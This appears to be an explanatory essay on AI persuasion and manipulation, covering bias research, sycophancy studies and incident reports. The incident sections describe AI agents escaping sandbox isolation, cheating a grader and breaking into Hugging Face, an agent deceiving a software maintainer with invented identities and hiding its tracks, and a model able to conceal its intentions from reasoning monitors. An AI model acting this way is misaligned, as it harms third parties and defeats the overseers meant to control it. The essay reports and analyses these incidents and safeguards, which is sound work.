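In a further study, people who had rated themselves as better than average read about how bias could have affected those ratings, and still insisted that the ratings were accurate. In another, pairs of people took a test of social intelligence and then judged how valid it was. Participants thought a partner was biased for praising the test after doing well or criticising it after doing badly, but considered their own judgements unbiased when they did the same.

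Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, explains that this happens partly because people look inward for signs of bias and find none, since bias usually works outside awareness. They also assume that they see the world as it is, so they conclude that anyone who disagrees must be biased.

If the explanation is right, whether people notice manipulation should depend on how it feels. A false deadline creates pressure that the victim may recognise, though not always in time. Fraud often comes to light later, when the money has gone. But a person who has slowly come to share a chatbot's opinion of her sister has no financial loss to alert her, and the opinion seems to be her own.

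### Showing people that they can be fooled

Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested whether training could help people resist deceptive persuasion in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002). The illusion is the belief that such persuasion works only on other people. Participants learned to ask whether the authority in an advertisement was a real expert on the product or only looked like one. Afterwards, they found advertisements with bogus authorities less persuasive and advertisements with genuine ones more persuasive, so the training had not just made them suspicious of everything. In a second experiment, the effect carried over to new advertisements, lasted beyond the session and appeared outside the laboratory.

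In the third experiment, which dealt with the illusion itself, participants resisted most when the researchers also showed them that a bogus authority had just fooled them. This makes sense if people exempt themselves from general warnings, since someone who has just fallen for a trick can hardly say that it works only on others. A bank could apply this by sending its staff a harmless fake transfer request and then telling those who approved it that it was fake.

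In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, participants who saw through one of Claude's deceptions similarly followed its later advice less often. But both kinds of learning depend on a deception being exposed. The training also taught people to recognise only one trick, the false expert, in advertisements that could not reply. A chatbot can try a different trick if someone doubts its false expert.

### Telling a machine from a person

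In a Turing test, a judge holds text conversations and tries to work out who is human. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each judge talk to a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. Judges who guessed at random would mistake the machine for the person half the time.

| System | How often judges took it for the human |
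|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to adopt a humanlike persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, told to do the same | 56% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

These judges were on their guard because their task was to spot the machine, yet GPT-4.5 still fooled nearly three quarters of them. They must have detected some difference between the machine and the human, since reversing every verdict would have made them right 73 per cent of the time. They drew the wrong conclusion from that difference, perhaps because they had an outdated idea of how a machine writes.

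ELIZA is a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's statements into questions. It did about as well as GPT-4o, a far more capable system, which suggests that passing for a person depends partly on a system's instructions. This gives some support to the weak form of the gullibility claim, because a program with almost no intelligence fooled nearly a quarter of judges. Neither program was being used to get anything from the judges, though, and the conversations lasted only five minutes. A woman who talks to the same stranger for a month has many more chances to notice something odd, but she probably isn't looking for it.

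Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich experimented on people who did not know that they were taking part. The researchers used AI to write comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the bots posted more than a thousand comments. Their invented identities included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement.

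Nobody on the forum had consented, and its moderators learned of the experiment only afterwards. iAfrica reports that the researchers' instructions to the AI models falsely claimed that users had given informed consent. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university defended its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning. Its ethics committee had recommended changes beforehand, but the university said the committee's decisions were not legally binding. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", and the company banned the accounts.

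According to iAfrica, in a draft of the findings the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by how often people marked their view as changed. Users also "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments, according to the draft. If so, people noticed that they had changed their minds, and said so publicly, but did not notice that an AI had persuaded them.

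The data cannot support much more than that. 404 Media later reported in *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* that the researchers had decided not to publish, so the figures never went through peer review. Willison notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that human researchers reviewed the comments before posting them, so the bots were not working alone. The invented identities also make the comparison unfair. A reader may be persuaded by a trauma counsellor's experience rather than her argument, and honest users cannot claim experience they don't have. Someone who suspected a bot may also have kept quiet because of the forum's extensive rules about civility.

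### Whether a label helps

A law could require companies to label what their AI systems write. This would protect people if they were vulnerable mainly because they didn't know they were dealing with an AI.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested authorship labels on AI-written messages about public policies. Some participants were told that an AI had written the message, some that a human had, and some saw no label. Of those who saw a label, 94.6 per cent believed it. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change that effect, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they meant to share it.

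Earlier studies disagreed about the effect of attributing a message to AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written than when the same arguments were attributed to a human, especially an expert. In another, people disliked vaccine messages more when they thought an AI, rather than a health authority, had written them. In a third, people who were told that advice came from AI rated the source as less competent but were just as willing to use the advice.

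Some of this disagreement may come from what the researchers measured. When people rate how persuasive an argument is, their ratings can reflect their opinion of AI, whereas comparing their views before and after reading shows how the argument affected them. Someone may sincerely say that they don't trust AI and still be persuaded by its argument about bus fares. Studies that use ratings would then find that an AI label lowers an argument's score, while studies that measure changes in people's views would find that the label has little or no effect.

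A reader who is persuaded by a message labelled "AI" isn't necessarily being foolish, because an argument can be good whoever wrote it. The label doesn't show whether the facts are true, who paid for the message or what they want from the reader. A warning about the sender's purpose might work better, but these experiments did not test one, and swindlers won't label their messages anyway.

### Flattery

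People are even less likely to notice influence that they enjoy. Chatbots tend to agree with their users and praise them, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because of this tendency.

Cheng and colleagues studied the effects of sycophancy in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). Participants considered a conflict with another person and got a response from either a sycophantic model or one less inclined to take their side. Those who got the sycophantic model became less willing to repair the conflict. They also rated its responses as higher in quality, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again.

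The sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. A man who asks whether he was right to leave his brother's wedding early might get a sympathetic account of how tired he was, with no mention of his brother. The account could be entirely true, so he would find no error if he checked it. Cheng and colleagues conclude that anyone can be susceptible, not just people who are vulnerable or new to the technology.

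The experiments measured only what people said they were willing to do, and sometimes the user is in the right and has nothing to repair. Even so, the ratings are a problem. Flattery easily passes Mercier's plausibility check because it agrees with what the user already believes. It mostly makes him surer of that belief, so he has no change of mind to notice.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a related pattern, disempowerment, in 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. By disempowerment they mean roughly that a conversation distorts a person's picture of reality or leads them to judge or act in ways that are not really their own. In some conversations Claude emphatically agreed with users who believed that others were persecuting them, or who had a grandiose idea of who they were. In others it passed definite moral judgement on people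 it had heard about only from the user. It also wrote whole personal messages that users appeared to send word for word.

Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, or at most about 1,500 in the whole sample. They were considerably more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and the potential for disempowerment increased over the study period. At that rate, a service with 10 million conversations a day would have up to 10,000 severe cases daily, but the researchers counted conversations with the potential to disempower someone, not people harmed.

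Users gave these conversations higher approval ratings than others. As in the laboratory, people seem to like the replies that may be worst for them. The ratings don't prove that users failed to notice the influence, because someone may know that a chatbot is flattering her and still enjoy it. But they show that approval is a poor warning signal. A company that used approval to decide which replies to encourage could make its product more flattering without meaning to. Market forces may therefore help less than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, because customers may not punish a fault they mistake for good service.

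### Whose danger people underestimate

The third-person effect lowers people's estimates of the danger to themselves relative to the danger to others. People can therefore worry too little about themselves while worrying too much about others.

Altay and Acerbi found signs that people worry too much about misinformation. They tested five possible reasons for the worry, including a dislike of new technology and a belief that the world is dangerous. The third-person gap was the strongest predictor in both countries, with a correlation of 0.28 in the UK and 0.30 in the US. Low confidence in "people in general" accounted for most of this correlation, while confidence in friends and family hardly mattered. In a second pair of surveys, people who worried more were also more willing to like and share alarming headlines about misinformation.

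These correlations are modest, and the five factors together explained only about 10 per cent of the differences in worry. Still, they suggest that the gullibility claim would be popular whether or not it was true, because people readily believe that strangers are gullible. Altay and Acerbi mention the unfounded story, which has lasted for decades, that Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion caused mass hysteria across America. They also note that people generally spot false news well in surveys and mostly avoid disreputable sources. This is less reassuring about AI assistants, because people choose to consult them and often have good reason to trust them.

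Many Americans are also wary of AI. When the Pew Research Center surveyed American adults in June 2025, half said they were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, and only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. About 53 per cent had little or no confidence that they could tell whether AI or a person had made something. Many people, then, admit that they could mistake a machine's work for a person's. This fits the pattern that Pronin and colleagues found, because people who mistake an AI picture for a photograph often learn of it later, but nobody tells them that a chatbot has changed their opinion of a neighbour.

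Such surveys cannot show that people worry the right amount, because nobody knows how great the danger is. Altay and Acerbi cite research in which people in countries with more misinformation were not more worried about it, so the level of worry, high or low, may be a poor measure of danger. The evidence gives little reason to think that people underestimate the danger of AI overall, but fairly good reason to think that many underestimate their own exposure to influence. Most of the evidence about exposure, however, concerns news, advertising and everyday bias rather than conversations with machines.

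Officials can be as overconfident as David McFadzean was before he let Yudkowsky out of the box. A minister who worries that chatbots are influencing voters may never ask whether they are also influencing her own advisers, who use them to draft her briefings. A bank that trusts its staff to recognise manipulation takes a similar risk. A one-day delay on large transfers would protect its customers even if nobody noticed anything wrong.

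## What made AI systems dangerous in the cases on record

A bank that delays large transfers protects its customers without making any AI system less intelligent. Recorded incidents show whether such measures matter in practice, because we can examine how much the danger depended on a system's ability and how much on its propensity, its access and the safeguards around it.

We can't divide the blame into percentages, because these factors multiply. Suppose a company runs an AI system 10,000 times. The system tries something harmful in 1 per cent of runs, half of its attempts would work, and safeguards stop nine out of ten of those. The number of harmful incidents is then

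10,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 5

Halving the system's ability would halve the number of incidents, but so would halving its propensity or the share of attempts that get past the safeguards. A better test is whether the harm would still have happened if one factor had been different.

Five cases help show what made AI systems dangerous: a chatbot that flattered its users, a break-in by AI systems being tested, an attempt to deceive a programmer, a model released in two versions, and a laboratory trial. They are not a random sample, because developers, government testers and researchers chose to publish them, while swindlers who use AI successfully have good reason to keep quiet. The cases can therefore show that a factor mattered, but not how often it does.

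### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, Bloomberg reported that when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, ChatGPT provided them. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

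The update mainly made the model flatter users more often. This took no exceptional ability, since earlier versions could have written the same sentences. OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had combined badly. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, and together the changes weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

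The model also had wide access to people. In its first statement about the update, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Many of them asked for deeply personal advice, a use that OpenAI said had not been a primary focus. If the update had led one user in 100,000 into a serious mistake, 5,000 people would have made one.

The safety tests that could block a release at OpenAI mostly concerned malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured flattery, and a test of intelligence would not have caught the problem either. The model did well on the tests of its general behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

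This supports the weak form of the gullibility claim, though OpenAI's account doesn't include a count of people harmed. Users complained within days, which shows that people sometimes notice flattery. But this flattery was crude and began suddenly, and a model that became slightly more agreeable every month might never have caused a scandal.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents, language models that carry out long tasks on their own, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 computer-security problems. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They found ways to exchange messages and get online, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face. They also gained full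 control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

The number of agents made a great difference. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They divided the work, and one agent became a kind of manager, sending about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents risked their own tasks by running experiments to gain information for the group. METR concluded that the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

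Karnofsky had imagined many human-level systems working together against people, and this was a much smaller example of such cooperation. But the agents were trying to pass a test, not to overthrow anyone. Within hours they had found a way to produce the right answers by cheating. They wrongly expected the automatic marker to check how they had got the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the marker. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. The agents could break into a well-defended company but spent days trying to get past a check that did not exist, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel's word "strange" suits them.

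The agents still had to be capable. They found and combined security flaws that the defenders did not know about, and a thousand copies of a much weaker model would probably have achieved very little.

How likely the agents were to break rules depended heavily on the task and the setting. Before the incident, there were 198 ExploitGym problems that no OpenAI model had solved. These made up 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of the problems that the agents discussed with each other. Instead of giving up on them, many agents tried increasingly risky approaches. OpenAI also found that a training run that contributed to the main model had rewarded this kind of cheating, which became more common during the run.

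After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model working on ExploitGym attacked the surrounding computer systems. Running the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold without changing its underlying ability. That might still not be enough when a company runs a model very often, and METR says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If 10 per cent of 20,000 agents would otherwise have attacked something, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 20 attackers.

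OpenAI had better safeguards than the ones it was using. It already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the protections around its products would also have recognised the activity as unsafe. Staff had seen warning signs as well. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents getting online without permission, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was.

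OpenAI reached these conclusions about its safeguards after the event, when it knew what to look for. METR did not investigate these conclusions, so it can't confirm them. METR's own findings are also limited, because three researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Manipulating people played little part in the break-in. Greenblatt (2026) noted in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". When one agent proposed emailing a real person to ask for access, another told it not to do so without explicit consent.

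However, the agents easily misled one another. One agent paused because it had reasoned that it should not run unauthorised code on a real company's systems. Another then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. The message used urgency and authority as crudely as a human swindler might. Some agents refused to join in because they recognised that the attack was wrong. Anyone who plans to have AI systems supervise one another should therefore ask how gullible the supervisors are.

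### The maintainer who refused

Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, caught agents trying to deceive real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a computer-security challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

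In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then invented several identities and used them to press one of them to accept the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

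This is a clear attempt to outwit a person, because the agent used planning and deceit to get past a maintainer whose job was to keep bad code out. Unlike Yudkowsky's gatekeepers, the maintainer could examine the code, work in public and end the conversation at any time. A member of the public was also suspicious of the code and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment.

One refusal is weak evidence that people can resist such attempts, because swindlers expect most of their targets to say no. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Failed deceptions may also be easier to discover than successful ones, since a maintainer who had believed the agent would have had no reason to complain. AISI found this attempt when its security staff noticed unusual network traffic.

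The models seem to have differed in propensity. Mythos 5 accounted for 9 of the 10 runs, or 21 per cent of the 43 runs in which AISI used it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other one, or 3 per cent of its 35 runs. The other five models accounted for none in their 44 runs. But the runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the internet that later agents found and used.

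AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to see what the models could do. It had not told the agents to leave the public alone. Some tasks also contained mistakes that led the agents to conclude that no legitimate solution existed. These mistakes don't fully explain the behaviour, because agents acted the same way in other runs when they had everything they needed. AISI does not know how far the agents understood that the people were real.

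So the agent had the ability to plan a deception, the propensity to try it and access to its target. The safeguard that stopped it was a person reading code carefully.

### One model with two levels of safeguards

In most incidents several factors change at once. Two products that Anthropic announced on 1 September 2026 come closer to a controlled comparison. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. Anyone can use Fable, but it has extra filters that block dangerous requests in fields such as biology and computer security. An older model may answer the blocked requests instead. Mythos relaxes some of these filters for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

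Fable and Mythos would get the same score on an intelligence test that avoided the blocked subjects, but Fable would give much less help to a stranger who wanted to attack a power station. Anthropic had released an earlier pair on the same principle, warning that without safeguards the model's abilities could be misused to cause serious damage.

Mythos is not necessarily the more dangerous product as Anthropic sells it, because vetted users are less likely to misuse it. The most dangerous arrangement would be to give everyone the version with fewer filters. A user's intentions, which no test of the model will measure, can matter as much as the system's intelligence.

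The model itself also resists some misuse. In one evaluation, Anthropic gave it 61 malicious programming requests ten times each, without the additional filters used in Anthropic's products, and it refused 90.3 per cent of the time. However, a criminal can repeat a refused request, and the model did not refuse about 59 of the 610 attempts.

Ability still matters, because a failed safeguard can allow more damage when the model is more capable. A weaker model would need less protection than Fable, which Anthropic puts strong filters on because the model behind it is so capable. Anyone who stole the weights would have that ability without the filters.

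### Novices in the laboratory

Biology is a different kind of test because people have to turn an AI system's answers into physical work. In 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial with 153 novices, testing whether language models from mid-2025 helped with laboratory tasks. The models produced no significant gain on the trial's main measure.

Models of that period already did very well on written science tests, so an official who judged the danger by those scores would have expected a bigger effect. A novice in a laboratory needs steady hands and practice as well as information. He also has to notice when something looks wrong, and he can't ask a model about a problem he hasn't noticed. Users' lack of skill can therefore limit a system's power, even when the system has far more information than they do.

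However, the lack of a significant gain doesn't prove that the models gave no help. A trial with about 76 people in each group would usually fail to detect an increase in the success rate from 50 per cent without AI to 60 per cent with it. Models have also improved since mid-2025. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It based that judgement on its own evaluations, not on a trial in which people tried to make one. The two findings are compatible because they concern models a year apart and measure different things.

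### Whether danger rises with general ability

In four of these cases, the same or similar ability could have led to a very different result. But AISI's tests of successive models show that intelligence still matters.

AISI tests models on computer-security problems at several levels of difficulty. Before April 2025, no model could solve any at the expert level. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved them 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's results for four models, including a slightly lower figure for Mythos Preview.

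| Model | Success on expert-level security tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |

Longer attacks show the same trend. AISI tests models on a simulated company network. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. GPT-5.5 later finished in 2 of 10 attempts.

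These are general models that also write essays and prove theorems. Their skill at breaking into computers has grown along with their other skills, so someone who followed only their general progress would have been right to expect more dangerous cyberattacks. This is evidence against the strong form of the yardstick claim, which holds that comparing machines with people is useless for judging danger. A model that can do 20 hours of an expert attacker's work is more worrying than one that can't. But no one could have predicted from a general score when models would first take over a whole network.

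More capable models may also do more damage without being asked. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had again switched off OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse.

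Astra might have attacked more often because it was more inclined to, or because more of its attempts worked. The security company Irregular tested both models on attacks against real software and equipment. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on the easy tasks rose from 14 per cent for Sol to 63 per cent for Astra. Suppose that both models had started an unrequested attack in 45 per cent of AISI's runs, and that their attempts had then succeeded at the rates Irregular found:

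Sol: 0.45 × 0.14 = 6.3 per cent

Astra: 0.45 × 0.63 = 28.4 per cent

These figures are almost the same as AISI's. The calculation shows that greater ability could explain the whole increase without any change in propensity. It doesn't show what happened, because the tasks were different.

OpenAI's own tests suggest that Astra is less prone to misbehave than Sol, at least in some settings. OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely to take harmful actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or destroying data, when it browsed the web or did office work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that one of OpenAI's simulations recorded 34 serious violations by Astra in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600, compared with 73 by Sol. But Astra searched for passwords and similar credentials more often than Sol did.

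The results from AISI and OpenAI can both be right. A model that misbehaves less often than another may still do more damage if it has the skill to make each lapse more harmful. The two sets of tests also covered different work, and AISI removed a safeguard that ordinary customers would have. OpenAI says in its safety report on Astra that the model could hide its intentions from monitoring of its written reasoning when testers told it to try, although OpenAI still judged it less likely than Sol to break security and safety rules overall. Greater ability can therefore weaken a safeguard as well as make an attack more effective.

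### What developers measure

AI companies set thresholds for particular dangerous capabilities, rather than for IQ, and decide in advance what safeguards a model needs once it crosses one.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It judged that Mythos 5.1 could give enough help with known weapons to reach the lower one, CB-1. A model reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2.

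OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for each danger it tracks, High and Critical. According to Future AGI (2026), a model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. The break-in at Hugging Face shows why safeguards during development matter, since OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved.

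These thresholds still use people as the standard. CB-2 compares a machine with experts, and CB-1 concerns how much it helps a person with limited training. But each comparison specifies a group of people and a dangerous task, which makes it much more useful than a general statement that a model is cleverer than most graduates.

Developers also still use general ability to decide when to take precautions. Since the break-in, OpenAI has required monitoring of written reasoning whenever it trains or evaluates a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a sensible use of a rough measure, because the company can decide to monitor such a model without predicting exactly what it will do.

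Capability thresholds alone would not have prevented the flattering update, because the model had no new ability for a test to find. OpenAI acknowledged that it had reviewed general behaviour less rigorously than the risks it formally tracked. It said that problems such as deception and unreliability could block future releases, even when it could not measure them perfectly. Anthropic now also considers how its models are inclined to behave. In 2026 it raised its estimate of the risk that its models' own misbehaviour would cause catastrophic harm, from "very low" to "low", partly because of the incidents in security tests.

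### How the rules treat manipulation

Developers and regulators disagree about whether manipulation belongs among the dangers that need a threshold. OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks and weapons in its original 2023 framework, but removed it in April 2025, the same month as the flattering update. Under the revised framework, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if the harm would be sudden or irreversible. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its products for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

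This makes some sense. Persuasion usually works on one person at a time, and much of its effect fades, as Hackenburg and colleagues found. A framework meant for catastrophes may be the wrong way to deal with it. But a pensioner who has transferred her savings may not get them back, and a manipulated official could make an irreversible decision. Keeping persuasion in the framework probably wouldn't have stopped the flattering update, because the old category covered changing people's beliefs, and the update mostly confirmed them.

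Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, and Future AGI lists it among the misuse risks in the April 2026 version. The threshold covers models that someone could use to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm. It is hard to apply because it depends on outcomes, and DeepMind's own study found that a model's use of manipulative tactics was a poor predictor of whether it succeeded.

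Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and Europe, has two tiers for manipulation. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the practical steps in an influence campaign that would normally need several skilled organisations or people. To reach Tier 2, a model must be able to run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10 per cent human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships with people, exploit their trust and change their beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

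| | Status of manipulation | What the rules are concerned with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | not a tracked category since April 2025 | political use and misuse of its products |
| Google DeepMind | has its own capability threshold | large changes in belief or behaviour when the stakes are high |
| Anthropic | two tiers | automated influence campaigns, and at Tier 2 the abuse of personal trust |
| EU code of practice | one of four risks that signatories must assess | manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers |

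Anthropic's attempt to apply Tier 2 to Mythos 5.1 shows how hard this is to measure. Anthropic took a version of the model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests and asked it to run two campaigns, each lasting several weeks, on simulated social media. One was meant to discourage people from voting for a candidate, and the other to inflame divisions within a country. At the hardest setting, the model's median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32. Claude Opus 5 had scored 23.5 and 26, so this ability also seems to be rising from one model to the next.

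The score was in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company called the result inconclusive. The model scored close to the maximum, so the test could no longer distinguish a good manipulator from a better one. Claude also simulated the targets, so nobody could check a month later whether a voter who wrote that she trusted a new friend still believed what the friend had told her. The ordinary versions of the model refused to run the campaigns.

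Security tests are easier to interpret than manipulation tests, because an attacker either gets into a computer or does not, and researchers can use a spare computer as the target. Testing whether a model can seriously manipulate people requires human subjects, whom researchers can't ethically subject to serious harm. A company could therefore know quite precisely how well its model attacks networks but have only a rough idea of how well it deceives pensioners.

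Developers who sign the safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary code of practice must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. On manipulation, the code focuses mainly on attempts to influence large populations or people who make important decisions. Since February 2025, the EU's binding AI Act has also banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban covers harm to a single person, so it could apply to a chatbot that talked one pensioner out of her savings, even if the underlying model was well below any developer's threshold.
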